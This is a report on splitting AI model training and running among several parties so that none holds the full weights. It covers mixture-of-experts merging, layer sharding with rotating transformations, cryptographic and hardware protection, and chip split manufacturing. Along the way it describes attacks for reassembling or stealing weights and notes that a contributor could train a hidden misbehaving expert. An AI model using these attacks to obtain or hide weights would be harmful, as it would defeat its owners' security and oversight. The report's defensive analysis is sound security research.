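Most of these schemes use a mixture of experts. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, x, and passes it through dozens of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's numbers separately. A mixture of experts replaces that one network with several, called experts, and adds a router to choose among them. The router has its own list of numbers, rᵢ, for each expert. It computes a score rᵢ · x, runs only the few experts with the highest scores, and combines their outputs:

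y = Σ gᵢ · Mᵢ(x)

Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the weight gᵢ grows with that expert's score. Developers normally train the router and all the experts together on all the data. The router learns where to send each token, and each expert adapts to the tokens it gets.

An expert is an example of a module, a part of a model that developers can train separately and combine with others. An expert is useless by itself because it can't read or write text without the attention parts. This would suit a compartmentalized program very well if a performer could train an expert without having the rest of the model.

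### Earlier ways to train separately

Federated learning, which dates from the mid-2010s, lets participants train copies of one model on their own data. They send their updates to a server, which averages them and sends the result back, so every participant repeatedly receives the complete model. *MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) lists other drawbacks: federated learning needs resource-intensive synchronization, it often performs worse when participants' data differ, and the updates can reveal private data.

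Branch-Train-Merge (2022) lets participants train their copies of a model independently, without synchronizing them, and averages the copies' predictions. Branch-Train-MiX (2024) combines the copies' feed-forward networks into one mixture of experts, but someone has to train the router on data from every participant. *MixtureKit* (2025) describes Branch-Train-Stitch, which keeps the separate models intact and trains small connecting layers between them.

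### How FlexOlmo combines private experts

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), presents a way to avoid pooling the data. It starts with a public model with 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Suppose a newspaper publisher wants to contribute. It downloads the public model and adds a second expert to every layer, initially a copy of the layer's existing feed-forward network. It freezes the public model's weights, then trains the new expert and its router numbers on 50 billion tokens of its own articles. A publisher of math textbooks can do the same at another time, without contacting the newspaper.

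Each owner then gives the integrator its expert and its router weights. The integrator adds the experts to the public model side by side and stacks the router weights into one full router. The experts fit together because each was trained to work alongside the same frozen model. When experts were trained without it, the merged model averaged 38.8 in a four-expert test, barely above the public model's 36.9.

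The router is the weak point because it learns during training to choose between the public expert and either the news or the math expert, but never between news and math. Shi and colleagues lower every new expert's score by a learned or chosen amount so that the router picks it only when it has a clear advantage. According to *DistMoE* (Singha, Biondi and colleagues, 2026), separately trained experts can still diverge until their router scores are no longer comparable.

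The integrator can also tune the merged router on public documents that resemble each owner's private data. Shi and colleagues call this step optional, and in their eight-expert test it raised the average score only from 51.3 to 52.4. Tuning mattered much more for the seven-expert version that Ai2 released, which scored 39.3 without it and 52.0 with it, according to the model card for Ai2's *Flex-public-7B-1T*. Without tuning, the merged release was worse than the public model everyone had started from, which scored 42.4.

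The four-expert test compared FlexOlmo with several alternatives, using public web text, math, educational text and code.

| Model | Average | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Math model alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, final training on public data only | 40.0 | 16.8 | 6.4 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
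| Joint training, same computing power, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, all the data, twice the computing power | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

With the same data, FlexOlmo's separately trained model scored 3.7 points lower on average than a jointly trained one, and almost ten points lower in coding. But joint training needed twice the computing power to get that advantage, and with equal computing power it scored slightly below FlexOlmo. Training separately might therefore not reduce performance for a program short of chips, but it would for one short of good data.

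In this test, Shi and colleagues simulated the private owners' closed datasets and trained every expert themselves, so the scores don't reflect the misunderstandings and incompatible software that real performers would bring.

### What an owner gives away, and can take back

The newspaper keeps its articles but hands over weights trained on them, and those weights can reproduce some of the text. Shi and colleagues tested this risk by giving models the openings of 10,000 math documents and checking how often the output matched the rest almost word for word. A model trained on the documents reproduced 1.6% of them, the merged model 0.7%, and a model not trained on them 0.1%, presumably because some openings have an obvious continuation. For sensitive data, they recommend differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one document can influence the weights. Because the integrator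 can't read the articles, it can't easily tell whether a contributor has trained its expert to misbehave.

An owner that wants to leave can have its expert deleted without any retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but barely changed on other tasks. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, said in an Ai2 newsletter (2025) that an owner could opt out "without any major damage at inference time".

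Deleting the news expert removes it from only one copy of the merged model, so anyone who saved an earlier copy still has it. Unlike Oak Ridge, which could withhold further uranium shipments, the newspaper has nothing more to withhold unless the integrator wants an updated expert.

### Who can run FlexOlmo

Anyone can download the public model from Ai2 and run it. It averaged 42.4 in the eight-expert test, against 52.4 for the merged model. Those averages understate how far it falls short, because it scored only 8.2 in math, against 48.5 for the merged model. Still, every contributor needs a copy of the shared model to train an expert, so if it were close to the frontier, every contributor would hold a near-frontier model from the first day.

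Each contributor also keeps the capability it adds. A model trained only on the math data scored 53.1 in math, higher than the merged model. The math publisher would lack the news and coding experts, but it would have a general model and all of the program's mathematical ability. If the dangerous capability lies in one field, such as finding software flaws, the performer in charge of that field may not need the others.

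The released version of the merged model has 33 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 66 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. In MetaMoE, a similar scheme, contributors send the server their experts, their router numbers and a list of useful public documents, and the server sends the finished model back to all of them. A group of hospitals would join to get that model, but a program meant to keep the complete capability from its performers would have to leave out the last step.

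Follow-up work makes the parts smaller. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes a Danish project that replaces most full-size experts with compact adapters, for institutions that can't share their data. The project's *FlexMoRE* (2026) cut the number of weights by 67% while improving performance, although reasoning tasks needed larger adapters than factual ones. An adapter can't run without the shared model, so a thief who took only the adapter would get little. But the Danish team wants users to download the parts they need and run them on their own machines, which makes the combined model easier to copy.

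Withholding a few experts may also leave a performer with most of the model's capability. Ai2's *EMO* (2026) is a mixture of experts trained jointly so that its experts specialize by topic, and one-eighth of them are enough for nearly full performance on a given task.

### PC-MoE keeps the experts at home

*PC-MoE* (Zhang, Ding and Low, 2025) keeps the experts on their owners' computers, so nobody has to assemble them in one file. In the paper's main test, eight parties fine-tune a mixture-of-experts model. Each party has its own data, router and copy of the attention modules, but only one-eighth of the experts.

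Suppose a hospital is training on a medical question. Its computer processes the question until the router selects an expert that belongs to a university. The hospital sends the university the list of numbers that represents the token. The university runs its expert and continues through its own layers until a router selects an expert somewhere else. At the end, the numbers return to the hospital, which compares the model's answer with the correct one. Corrections travel back along the same path, and each party updates only its own weights. The text, the correct answers and the weights stay with their owners.

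Across seven benchmarks, the parties averaged 40.28 this way, compared with 40.92 when they pooled their data and 38.62 when each trained alone. They also needed about a third as much memory at peak. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an attacker given the corrections for every expert could reconstruct the training questions. The attacker recovered between 2% and 8% of the individual words and no two-word sequences. The researchers did not run a similar attack on the numbers passed forward through the network, which the other parties also see.

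This approach comes closer than FlexOlmo to leaving nobody with the complete trained model, because even using the model after training requires the other parties' experts. A large enough group could still combine what its members hold, and Zhang and colleagues assume that large conspiracies are unlikely.

The more serious limitation is that little of the capability depends on cooperation. All the parties started from the same weights, and a party that fine-tuned the whole model on its own data reached 96% of the collaborative score. A little over half of the collaborative gain came from a single benchmark. The result shows that dividing the last stage of training protects little if every party already has the weights from the earlier stages. Because these were small fine-tuning runs, they don't show what eight parties could achieve by pretraining a model together.

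### One performer for each stage

A program could also divide the work by stage, as a supply chain does. One performer would prepare the data, another would pretrain the model, a third would post-train it, and a fourth would build tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code.

The data performer needs a description of the text to collect and perhaps some test results showing which text helps. It delivers a dataset and never has access to the model. The pretraining performer needs the dataset in readable form, the training code, and a cluster. It produces the base model and can easily keep a copy.

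The post-training performer has to receive all the base model's weights, and probably has to change many of them. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tried to post-train experts with the shared layers frozen, as FlexOlmo does. A tool-use expert scored 20.3, barely above an untrained model's 19.6, because it couldn't learn the new tokens that mark a tool call. Once they let the model's input and output layers change, it scored 46.4. Reinforcement learning on math problems also made no progress until they unfroze the shared layers.

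Post-training specialists also need some of the earlier performers' data. A math expert trained only on math examples became so much worse at everything else that its overall score fell from 31.3 to 25.8. Adding the general examples used to train the original model raised the score to 36.8. A strict barrier between post-training and the earlier stages would therefore substantially hurt the model's performance.

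The tool performer needs much less. It can build a search engine with only the format of the model's requests and a way to send test questions. If the model has to learn to use the search engine, the tool performer can write practice tasks and scoring programs for the post-training performer to run.

The data and tool performers never need to hold the model, but the pretraining performer holds the base model and the post-training performer holds the complete capability. The pretraining performer could probably match it by doing its own post-training. In Morrison and colleagues' comparison, post-training alone, on openly available datasets, raised a model's average score from 31.3 to 47.8.

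Splitting post-training among several performers would do little to change this. Morrison and colleagues trained separate experts for math, code, tool use and safety, then merged them into a model that averaged 49.1. A single model retrained on everything, including an intermediate stage of training on specialized text, averaged 50.5. The loss from merging was small, but each expert already had nearly all of the merged model's ability in its own field. In math, for example, the math expert alone scored 55.8 and the merged model scored 56.2.

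Withdrawal is also less complete than in FlexOlmo. Merging averages the shared layers that the specialists changed, so deleting the math expert leaves traces of its training in those layers. Whoever holds the merged file can leave out any module, including the safety expert. The version without it scored 74.9 on safety tests, compared with 94.0 for the full model.

### Can the shared part be smaller?

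In all these schemes, contributors start from a capable model. *Mixture of Training* (Sabry, Augenstein and colleagues, 2026) reduces what has to be shared. It divides a planned 12-layer model into two blocks of six layers. Each contributor trains one block between frozen layers from a much smaller model, which took about 11% as much computing power to train as the full model would. Each contributor therefore holds half of the final model's layers and a small working model to test them in.

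The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. Ordinary joint training reached 15.0. The two blocks reached 19.3 when first joined, and four smaller blocks reached 24.8, so dividing the model more finely made it worse. After longer separate training and some training of the joined model, the two-block version also reached 15.0, but it used 40% more tokens and, counting the small model, 6% more computing power.

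This is the most promising result for a program meant to keep a capable model away from its contributors. But the final training that closed the gap requires the complete model, so the integrator has to hold it.

### What is known about larger models

Sabry and colleagues' model has only 1.3 billion weights, and they measured how well it predicts text, not how well it reasons. FlexOlmo's largest version has 37 billion weights, built around a 7-billion-weight base. One company separately post-trained experts based on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, and then merged them. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that this merging did better than reinforcement learning on all the company's tasks at once, which failed to maintain performance across them. However, the company did not need to compartmentalize the work, so it could compare the experts freely before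 choosing how to combine them.

These experiments are all far below frontier scale, and they don't establish whether the loss from separate training would grow or shrink in a larger model. Shi and colleagues did get one result that gives some reason for optimism. When they applied their method to a stronger base model trained on 4 trillion tokens, the merged model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for a conventional model trained with the same computing power. But the merged model needed two and a half times as much computing power to run.

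Quality also seems to depend on how much the contributors know about each other's work. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) found that merging pure specialists improved some skills at the expense of others, and no merging ratio preserved them all. Specialists that had also trained on each other's objectives combined much better. Morrison and colleagues' general examples and MetaMoE's shared public documents helped in a similar way. A program can share such material without revealing its most sensitive data, but contributors who train on each other's objectives each end up with a more complete model.

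## Training and running a model whose weights nobody holds whole

Most schemes for combining separately trained experts leave an integrator with a file that contains the whole model. A program could avoid creating that file by keeping the weights in separate pieces while both training and running the model. There are a few ways to attempt this, and they differ widely in the resources they need. The usual form of distributed training does not qualify, because it copies the whole model to every site.

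### Distributed training copies the whole model

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, lets several data centers train one model over fairly weak connections. As *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes it, each site receives the current model and trains its own copy for H steps. The sites then average their changes and start again from the updated model:

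Δ = (1/M) · Σ (θ − θₘ)

θ ← OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

Here M is the number of sites, θ is the weights they all started from, θₘ is site m's weights after its H steps, and OuterOpt is the rule that turns the average change into an update. The sites communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, which cuts the traffic between them by roughly a factor of H.

But θ is the complete set of weights, and every site has a copy, so a thief needs to steal from only one of them. If each of ten sites has a 5% chance of having its copy stolen in a year, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 40%.

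*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a newer version from Google that divides the weights into fragments and sends them to a central synchronizer one at a time, though each site still holds every fragment. It is designed to keep training going when machines fail. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a single synchronized cluster got useful work out of 40% of its capacity, while sixteen independent groups got 86%. This would help a program spread its chips among several operators, but each operator would end up with the whole model.

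### Giving each participant some of the layers

Model parallelism divides a model's weights into shards, slices that can't produce the model's output alone. Developers already use it inside data centers because a frontier model doesn't fit on one chip. In pipeline parallelism, each participant holds a shard made of consecutive layers. The first participant runs the text through its layers and sends the resulting lists of numbers, called activations, to the second, which runs them through its own layers and passes the results on. The last participant produces the probabilities for the next token. During training, corrections travel back along the same route, and each participant updates only its own shard.

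This can work over the internet, at least for models far below the frontier. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) cites a public run that trained a 7.5-billion-weight model this way, and a system called Petals that runs a 70-billion-weight model at about six tokens a second.

If four performers each held a quarter of the layers, none of them could run the model alone. Any of them could also stop the model by switching off its own servers, so even after training each would keep a veto like the one Oak Ridge had over the bomb. But a bankrupt or uncooperative performer could also halt the model, or destroy it by deleting its layers. Spare copies of the layers would prevent that, but they would give a thief more places to steal them from.

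Ordinary shards also fit together, so the performers could pool them. One dishonest participant might even collect them all over time. Long and colleagues consider an open network in which anyone with a suitable computer can join. The network divides the model into S stages, keeps R copies of each, and assigns computers to them at random. An attacker who controls a fraction p of the computers can leave and rejoin under new names to get a different stage. If the network redraws the assignments T times, the attacker's chance of having seen every stage is

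[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S

With 20 stages and ten copies of each, an attacker who controls 0.1% of the computers has about a 0.01% chance of having held every stage after 100 draws, and about a 99.9% chance after 1,000.

Companies in a government program couldn't easily rejoin under false names, but a foreign intelligence service could get a similar result by copying one performer's shard this year and another's the next. As with research compartments, the risk of losing the whole model would grow each year.

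### Shards that go out of date

Unextractable Protocol Models, a method from Long and colleagues at Pluralis Research, makes stolen shards expire. Pluralis wants people to pool their computers, train a large model and share the income from it, but nobody would pay for access if a participant could take the weights. The method keeps the weights secret while leaving the code and training data open.

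Suppose one performer's shard multiplies its input by a matrix A, and the next performer's shard multiplies the result by a matrix B. Together they compute BA. The two performers now choose a random matrix T that has an inverse, T⁻¹. The first replaces A with TA and the second replaces B with BT⁻¹. The output stays the same, because T and its inverse cancel:

(BT⁻¹)(TA) = BA

After a while they do this again with a different matrix. A thief who has the second shard from time 1 and the first shard from time 2 gets

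(BT₁⁻¹)(T₂A) = B(T₁⁻¹T₂)A

which is wrong unless T₁ and T₂ happen to be equal. Ordinary numbers show the same effect. Let A be 2 and B be 3, so the correct product is 6.

| | First shard | Second shard | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Time 1, T = 5 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Time 2, T = 10 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| First shard from time 1, second from time 2 | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |

The thief in the last row could repair the model by doubling the first shard. With single numbers, that factor would be easy to find. But in Llama 3.2 1B, one of the models in the experiments, each T has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, so the missing factor contains over four million numbers. Long and colleagues call it the bridge matrix. The participants apply each new transformation on top of the old ones and then delete it, so after several changes nobody has a record of the bridge matrix.

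Someone who was present during a change knows that one transformation and could use it to connect shards from just before and just after the change. New participants therefore have to wait two changes before they receive a shard.

Unlike BA, real networks have nonlinear steps between the multiplications, and T and T⁻¹ don't cancel across those steps. Long and colleagues therefore put the transformations where one matrix feeds directly into another. They also had to deal with normalization, which rescales each list of numbers according to its overall size. A general T changes that size, so each shard stores an extra matrix that recovers the original size.

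Another feature of transformers makes the method stronger. Each layer adds its input to its output, so some of its weights depend on the transformations at both of its boundaries. A thief can't repair the boundaries one at a time and needs every stage from within three consecutive changes. The chance of success over T changes is then roughly

(T − 2) · (3pR)^S

For the attacker with 0.1% of the computers, the probability is below one in 10²⁴ even after a million changes, which would take about a year if the network makes one every 30 seconds.

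### How well it worked

Long and colleagues first tested whether the transformations damage a finished model. They applied 10,000 of them to Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, which have about half a billion and one billion weights. At 32-bit precision, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. At the lower precisions that developers usually use to run models, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable. The researchers solved this by keeping a high-precision copy of each shard on disk, transforming that copy, and then rounding it for use.

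With a change every 30 seconds, the Llama model took about 3% longer to answer, used 0.1% more bandwidth and needed 10% more chip memory. In training, one change every 100 steps added 1.6% to the time. For GPT-2 models of three sizes trained on 1.9 billion tokens, the final loss stayed within 0.01 of that from ordinary training, provided the transformations were orthogonal, that is, preserved lengths. Stronger distortions made training worse or caused it to fail. The experiments used a training procedure called Muon, because the more common Adam stores squared values, which lose the signs that the transformation needs.

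They also tested what a thief could do with a complete but mismatched set of shards. The joined Llama shards had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Fine-tuning them to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train such a model from scratch, and reaching 17 took about 80%. If the original run had cost a billion dollars, the thief would still have to spend at least $600 million. That would stop most criminals. A government might be able to pay, but it would still have to do most of the work of training its own model.

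The 60% figure is for the attack they tried, which adjusted the stitched weights directly. A thief might instead leave those weights alone and search only for the missing bridges. Each bridge has four million numbers and the model has over a billion, so this could take much less compute.

The bridges are also vulnerable when the same input passes through them at both times. In the single-number example, an input of 1 leaves the first shard as 10 at time 1 and as 20 at time 2, which reveals the missing factor of 2. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical in a large network that sends data to random pipelines, and they propose checking participants' activations for fakes. The risk would be greater in a government program with only a few pipelines, because a spy with an account could send the same long prompt in January and in June.

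Related schemes have a poor record. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) mentions severe attacks on methods that protect models by splitting or shuffling them without cryptography, including one attack that recovered the weights. Unextractable Protocol Models differ from those schemes, but nobody should rely on them for a national secret until outsiders have tried hard to break them. All the experiments on these models so far ran on a single machine that simulated the network.

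### When participants collude

Changing the transformations doesn't stop participants who hold all the shards at the same moment, because those shards fit together. An honest majority, which Long and colleagues say their security depends on, isn't enough to prevent this. In the network with 20 stages and ten copies of each, a coalition with 30% of the computers has a 56% chance of covering every stage at once. Long and colleagues' own calculations assume that attackers control a very small fraction of the computers.

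A government program could do better than a random draw by checking identities and giving each performer one fixed stage. To assemble the whole model, all the performers would then have to conspire, or a spy would need someone inside each of them at nearly the same time. Zhang and colleagues, whose PC-MoE system leaves experts on their owners' computers, assume that each additional member multiplies the probability of a conspiracy by a constant factor below one. If that factor is one half, a conspiracy of four is one-eighth as likely as a betrayal by a single member. This isn't much protection for a program with only four performers, and the factor would be closer to one if they shared an owner or a cloud provider.

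The protection also has a drawback for the program. Long and colleagues warn that nobody can inspect or disable the weights of such a model, which would also help people who want to run a harmful one.

### Computing on shares

Secure multiparty computation hides the weights more thoroughly than Unextractable Protocol Models, in which each shard is a disguised part of the real model. Suppose one weight is 3. The program picks a random number, say 8, gives it to one server, and gives −5 to another, so that the two shares add up to 3. Each share is just a random number until someone combines it with the other, so neither server can work out the weight from its own share. To multiply the weight by a public input of 2, each server doubles its share, giving 16 and −10, and whoever receives both results adds them to get 6.

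The servers can easily add shares or multiply them by public numbers. The nonlinear steps require them to exchange many messages and use up random numbers prepared in advance. Das and colleagues identify these steps as the ones that use the most resources, whereas in ordinary computing the big multiplications do.

The program has to trust the servers' owners not to combine their shares. In most systems it also has to trust them to follow the instructions. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume that participants will do so even if they try to learn the hidden data. Some of the faster systems also need a dealer to prepare the random numbers, and a dealer who conspired with one server's owner could undo the protection.

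Only some of this research would help a divided program. Many systems have two parties and hide the user's question from the provider and the model's weights from the user, but the provider still has all the weights. The program would need a system that puts shares of the weights on separate servers.

*From Models to Services* (2026) reports that PUMA, which uses three servers, was the first to run a model with 7 billion weights and needed about five minutes per token. Das and colleagues put the time for each token after the first at 164 seconds. They project 27 minutes per token for a model with 70 billion weights and 2.6 hours for one with 405 billion. At 27 minutes per token, a 700-token answer, about a page, would take 13 days.

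The fastest approach, function secret sharing on graphics chips, would cut the 70-billion-weight model's time to about two minutes per token. It would also use up 1.4 terabytes of prepared random data, which would take about 20 minutes to move over a fast local network. More recently, *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran LLaMA-7B on a 64-token input in 8.9 seconds, using 134 gigabytes of such data. The system treats the weights as public by default, so hiding them would take more resources.

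Das and colleagues estimate that a private 70-billion-weight model costs between 1,000 and 100,000 times as much to run as an ordinary one. When their survey ended in July 2026, the largest model anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, and that run dated from 2024. Public models had by then passed a trillion weights. If training had even the lowest of these overheads for running a model, a three-month training run would take 250 years on the same chips.

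### Decrypting the weights inside the chip

A program could instead encrypt the weights and let only certain chips read them. This is known as confidential computing, and the protected area in which the chips work is a trusted execution environment. Before a machine receives the decryption key, it measures the software it is about to run and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The owner of the weights releases the decryption key only if both the signature and the measurement are correct. The machine can then decrypt the weights and run the model while its operator sees only encrypted data.

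Measuring the model also takes time, but only once. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), it took about a minute for a model with 8 billion weights.

Confidential computing slows a well-configured machine only slightly. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the same machine with and without it and found that a well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its output. Standard software settings lost 30–40%, which they consider avoidable. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the result, but even the higher loss is tiny compared with the slowdown from multiparty computation. The chips calculate as fast with protection as without it. The delays come from each operation that the main processor starts and from encrypting the traffic between chips, so they grow when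 a model needs many chips that communicate constantly.

The program has to trust the manufacturers and whoever houses the machines. *PAL*M* (2026), which uses the same kind of hardware to certify facts about models, says such systems usually assume that Intel's processor and Nvidia's graphics chip work as described and that nobody physically tampers with the hardware. The second assumption matters because Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes a way to break the protection with physical access to a server's memory connections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) takes the same position.

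Confidential computing works well against a hacker or a curious administrator who has only remote access, but it is weaker against the company that owns the building, which can open the servers. This is a serious limitation for a program meant to keep the weights from its own performers. The government could post guards or house the machines itself, but secrecy would then depend on the guards as much as on the chips.

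*CloakLM* (2026) notes that software for running models usually keeps the weights in large continuous blocks of memory and reads them in a predictable order. Anyone who can observe the memory or the connections between chips can therefore recover the weights more easily. CloakLM scatters the weights around the memory as an additional defense.

Someone also has to control the decryption key, and whoever does can get the whole model. The program could divide the key so that several performers had to approve each release of it, which would give each a veto over starting the model on a new machine. But this works only if training also takes place inside protected chips, because otherwise whoever trained the model can keep an unencrypted copy.

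Combining the two low-overhead methods may be best for a program with a handful of performers. Each performer would hold one shard in protected hardware, and neighbors would change their transformations regularly. A performer who broke into its own machines would then get only one shard, and a spy who collected the others later would find that they didn't match it. Nobody has tested this combination at frontier scale, but the published overheads suggest that it would slow the model by much less than half if the connections between performers were fast.

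### Using the model without holding it

None of these techniques changes what an authorized user can do with the model. In the example with A and B, the shards change repeatedly while the product stays at 6. A performer with an account can hold only a quarter of the layers, or none, and still ask the complete system to find flaws in a rival's software.

The program can revoke this kind of access more easily than it can recover a stolen file. It can close an account or limit the number of questions, and when the layers are divided among performers, any one of them can stop the service for everyone. The program can also record the questions, unless it uses a method that hides them too. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private computation may make abuse harder to detect, and suggest limiting access and auditing the answers when the system reveals them.

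A user who collects enough of the system's answers may be able to train a copy of the model. Even without a copy, whoever decides which questions the system answers controls the capability for as long as the performers keep their servers running.

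## What chip makers learned from splitting a design among factories

Chip designers have spent about twenty years trying to safely use factories they don't trust. Most companies that design chips own no factory, because an advanced one costs billions of dollars. Instead, they send a manufacturer, often overseas, a file that gives the position of every transistor and wire. The manufacturer needs this layout to make the chip, but could also use it to copy the design or to make extra chips and sell them. It could also add a hidden circuit, called a hardware Trojan, that leaks data or disables the chip at a critical moment.

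### Cutting a chip in two

Factories build a chip from the bottom up, making the transistors first and then adding up to ten or so layers of metal wiring. The lowest wires connect neighboring transistors, and the upper ones mostly link distant blocks. *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2013) describes a process in which the wires repeat every 130 nanometers in the lowest metal layer and every 1,600 in the highest. Because the upper wires are so much coarser, an old factory can make them even if it can't make the transistors and lowest wires.

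In split manufacturing, different factories make different layers of a chip, so that no untrusted factory sees the full design. The designer lays out the whole chip under rules that both factories can meet, then splits the design file at one of the metal layers. An advanced, untrusted factory gets the file for the lower layers, makes the transistors and the finest wires, and ships the unfinished wafers to a trusted factory. The trusted factory lines up its equipment with the exposed metal and adds the remaining wires. The untrusted factory sees nearly all the components but not the connections between blocks, so in theory it can neither copy the chip nor tell where a Trojan would do the most damage.

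Splitting a chip at a lower metal layer hides more of its wiring from the untrusted factory. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) reports that in one large test circuit, cutting at the eighth metal layer left only 1.2% as many loose wire ends as cutting at the second. But a lower cut requires the trusted factory to make finer wires, which is the kind of work the designer wanted to outsource.

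### The Trusted Integrated Chips program

Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed split manufacturing to DARPA around 2006. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, took up the idea and announced its Trusted Integrated Chips program in 2011. The government had closed its own chip factory at Fort Meade, and the accredited American factories it used instead could not make everything it needed. IARPA wanted access to the fastest commercial processes and assurance that nobody had altered or stolen the designs.

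Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* (2013) describes a five-year plan to move from 130-nanometer to 22-nanometer chips. GlobalFoundries made the transistor layers, and IBM's factory in Burlington, Vermont, added the wiring. Six teams designed chips and added their own components on top, such as an image sensor from Raytheon and a layer that handles light from Bell Labs. By October 2013 the program was moving to 65 nanometers and planned to reach 28 in June 2014.

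The chips worked. Perez and Pagliarini report almost no manufacturing faults and a performance loss of about 5%. Carnegie Mellon's split memory chips ran as fast as conventionally made ones and were 25% smaller, though the smaller size came from a new memory design that only the split version used.

Companies still didn't adopt the method. Perez and Pagliarini blame competition between factories, which rarely cooperate but would have to make their processes compatible. Designers also buy finished blocks, such as memories, from suppliers that don't offer them in a form anyone can split. A trusted factory also may not stay independent. In 2015 GlobalFoundries took over IBM's chip factories, including the one in Burlington, so one company owned both sides of the program's split.

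### Guessing the missing wires

Layout software places connected components close together because short wires are faster, use less power and take up less space. Rajendran and colleagues realized that the untrusted factory could therefore assume that loose ends close to each other belong together.

Their attack starts by turning the layout back into a circuit diagram with gaps. For each loose input, the attacker lists the outputs that could feed it and drops any that would send a signal around in a loop, since designers rarely do that. The attacker then connects the input to the nearest remaining output. In the smallest test circuit, this method found the right source for a loose input at (1, 6), because the correct output at (0, 6) was one unit away and a wrong one at (0, 5) was about 1.4 units away.

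The attack recovered 96% of the missing connections across nine small circuits. To defend against it, Rajendran and colleagues swapped connection points, fewer than 20 in most designs, so that the nearest match was often wrong. The attacker still got 87% of the connections right, but the reconstructed chips gave the wrong value for 42% of their output bits. Random guessing would get 50% wrong, so the copies were almost useless.

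The attack did much worse on larger circuits. Later researchers also tested a stronger version that handles all the missing wires together and uses more clues, such as the direction a cut wire was heading and how much load a component can drive. Perez and Pagliarini collected the results.

| Attack | Components in circuit | Connections recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest match, chip laid out in blocks | 3,513 | 94% |
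| Nearest match, chip laid out as one piece | 3,513 | 42% |
| Nearest match, chip laid out as one piece | 94,249 | under 1% |
| All wires together, more clues | 3,513 | 93% |
| All wires together, more clues | 94,249 | 17% |

In a circuit of 847,000 components, the best of several location-based methods found only about 5% of the connections. But one method could narrow the search to an area that contained the right match 82% of the time, so attackers could still learn a good deal about how a large chip was connected. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017) says that the stronger attack had already made most earlier defenses insecure.

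### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack

Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues proposed a formal measure called k-security in *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (2013). It assumes that the factory already has the full circuit diagram, perhaps from a spy at the design company, and wants to sabotage one particular gate (a component that performs a simple logical operation). To do this, the factory must identify that gate on the unfinished wafer.

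A matching pairs each gate g in the diagram with a gate m(g) on the wafer. It is possible only if paired gates have the same type and every wire visible on the wafer also appears in the diagram. The chip is k-secure if, for every gate g,

number of different values of m(g) over all possible matchings ≥ k

Each gate is then indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. For example, suppose the factory wants to sabotage the first AND in a chain of four gates, AND → OR → AND → OR.

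| Hidden wires | What the factory sees | k |
|---|---|---|
| None | AND → OR → AND → OR | 1 |
| First | AND on its own, and OR → AND → OR | 1 |
| Middle | AND → OR, and another AND → OR | 2 |
| All three | Two separate ANDs and two separate ORs | 2 |

Hiding the first wire gives no protection, because the factory can tell that the gate left on its own is the first AND. Hiding the middle wire leaves two identical pairs, so the factory has to guess which pair comes first or tamper with both. Hiding all three wires gives no further protection, since the circuit has only two gates of each type.

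Real circuits have a similar ceiling, and reaching it can require much more wiring. In one small benchmark circuit, hiding every wire raised k to 48 but made the wiring almost six times as long. Gates whose connections are hidden can't simply be placed next to the gates they connect to, and longer wires take up space and slow the signals. A later method added dummy gates and wires. In a small circuit, raising k to 25 this way increased the area by about 60% and made the wiring roughly four times as long. Another team disguised an adder by standardizing the size and spacing of its cells, which made it 55% larger and 14% slower.

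The k-security guarantee accounts for the types of gates and the visible wires but not for positions. Perez and Pagliarini note that Imeson and colleagues did not test their defense against an actual proximity attack. K-security also does not prevent copying, because a factory that has the full diagram already has the design.

### Chips that need a key

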